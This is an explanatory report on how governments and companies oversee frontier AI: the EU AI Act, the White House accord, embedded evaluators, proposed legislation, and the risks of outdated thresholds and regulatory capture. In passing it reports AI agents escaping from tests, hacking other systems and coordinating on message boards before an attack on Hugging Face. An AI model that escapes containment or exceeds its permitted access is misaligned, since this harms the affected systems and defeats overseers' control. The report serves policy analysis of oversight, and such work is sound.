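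The European Union's AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such risk. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, but it too lets companies define their own levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the code's terms, has tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the code, and warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels.

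The European law differs from the American ones in how it treats a company that gets this decision wrong. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest enforcement powers now in force would not apply to the tests in which the most serious incidents have happened.

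### The White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. They promised four layers of control:

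1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and that keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the superintelligence safety accord he signed with six AI companies morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning its promises into law might eventually make sense (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

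The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors are due a month before the standards they will check. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

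A larger weakness is that the auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. An auditor could truthfully report that every filter and monitor works as designed on a model that nobody should have released. Avani Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, asks who will audit the auditors and calls the gap she sees in the accord a "giant loophole" (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

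The government also reviews some models before release. In May 2026 it announced agreements to examine new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). In August it briefed companies on a wider voluntary framework, but kept the text private. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn the criteria or who the evaluators are. This secrecy undermines one of the main reasons for having thresholds, because outsiders who don't know what level a model was supposed to stay below can't tell whether the government let through a model that exceeded it.

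### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside auditor usually sees what a company chooses to show it, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period and can look for information itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish.

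OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

Both arrangements could catch problems sooner than an investigation after the event. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, might have heard from employees about the agents' message boards and asked why nobody had stopped them.

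Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed. Each redaction may have protected a real trade secret, but together they left the public to take METR's conclusion largely on trust. At OpenAI, limiting an assessment to an agreed scope could also keep the assessor from following a suspicion into another part of the company.

None of these evaluators has the regulatory powers of a bank examiner. They can tell the company, and in most cases the public, that a model is too dangerous, but they cannot stop it. Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". In Webindia123's account, however, the accord calls for independent assessments but does not mention assessors working inside a company. A signatory could probably meet its terms with an auditor who visits once a year.

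### Proposals to set the levels publicly

Several proposals from late 2026 would take at least part of the decision away from companies.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal from November, is the closest to the biosafety model. Federal agencies and national laboratories would jointly define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to models and facilities, and check during each model's development whether the safeguards match the risk.

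The framework is vaguer about what an examiner could do next. It proposes civil liability and penalties for defence contractors that knowingly hide serious risks or recklessly ignore warnings, but it does not specify whether anyone could halt a model when the examiner thinks the safeguards are too weak and the company disagrees.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI's assessment differs from a company's. The ten gaps it lists in Britain's rules include the lack of agreed risk thresholds, rights to examine models, controls on internal use and power to stop a release. The committee wants elected governments to decide which risks are acceptable, and it wants separate, stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone.

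Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Governments would get legal authority in advance to respond in steps, from more testing and monitoring to restricting a developer's computing power or putting a system under stronger public control. Limits on AI research done by AI would also tighten as systems became more capable and autonomous. Microsoft is more cautious about outright bans. It asks for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits, but does not say which capabilities those are.

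Congress also had three serious bills before it by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Federal agencies and laboratories | Federal examiners inside companies | Not specified |
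| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Government, through licences | Independent organisations | Government, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Independent organisations | Government |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Government, answerable to Parliament | Independent verifiers, with legal rights of access | Government, under new powers |
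| Microsoft | Governments | Companies, outside experts and government | Governments, in steps |

Only the SAFE AI Act would regulate the pace of development. Under it, a government centre could require companies to keep the growth of capabilities within stated bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. They would also give legal force to the kind of limit behind Amodei's proposed waiting period. The bill would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Liability avoids the need to decide beforehand whether a model is dangerous, but a developer might be unable to pay after a catastrophe.

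### Whether levels set by law would go out of date

California's SB 53 already shows how a legal definition can become outdated. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The definition excludes those models, however capable they are. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness likewise suggested that "static forms of regulation" may not suit the direction of technology.

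The usual reply is that the law should specify the harm to be prevented and let an agency update the tests. This seems right. A model that lets a novice make a contagious pathogen is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, however much computing power went into it, but the written tests that once separated safe models from dangerous ones have already stopped doing so. California's technology department can recommend new definitions every year, and the November framework lets agencies set the levels for the same reason.

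Slow procedures are harder to fix. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, models will be able to handle tasks about 23 times as long by then. A law on that schedule could take effect with its first tests already too easy.

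### Whether governments know enough

A government that cannot judge a model has to rely on the company's word. This is a serious problem because frontier companies can attract the experts governments need with high pay and the best models to study. Of the contributors to the Carnegie study, one writer now works at Anthropic and one adviser at OpenAI. Another writer, however, went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

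AISI is the best evidence that a government can build this expertise. Its simulated networks and replays of the Mythos 5 attacks produced some of the clearest findings about current models. But it made mistakes in setting up some of its tests, so even skilled government testers need somebody to check their work. Microsoft argues that governments should borrow methods and experts from industry while keeping the authority to decide. That would save time, but a regulator that depends on the industry for its methods may adopt the industry's view of which risks are acceptable.

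### Whether rules favour large companies

Audits and risk assessments cost roughly the same for small and large developers, so they take a bigger share of a small developer's budget. Large companies can also help write the rules. In 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture in AI, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

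SB 53 limits the cost by applying its heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Influence is harder to limit, and secrecy makes the problem worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about Washington keeping its August framework private. A company that was not at the briefing could not tell what it would be volunteering for. Published levels would let small developers see which rules applied to them before they spent money on a model.

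Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in urging the Senate to let government set binding standards, because large companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". They also asked Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. Senators were negotiating a draft that month that would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

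Exempting small companies is also risky, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. A small developer could copy a leading model's abilities months later and release the weights. The Commons committee has a similar worry about open models from China, which British companies can easily adopt and regulators cannot recall. A national law can restrict their commercial use at home, but it will not stop a criminal from downloading a copy.
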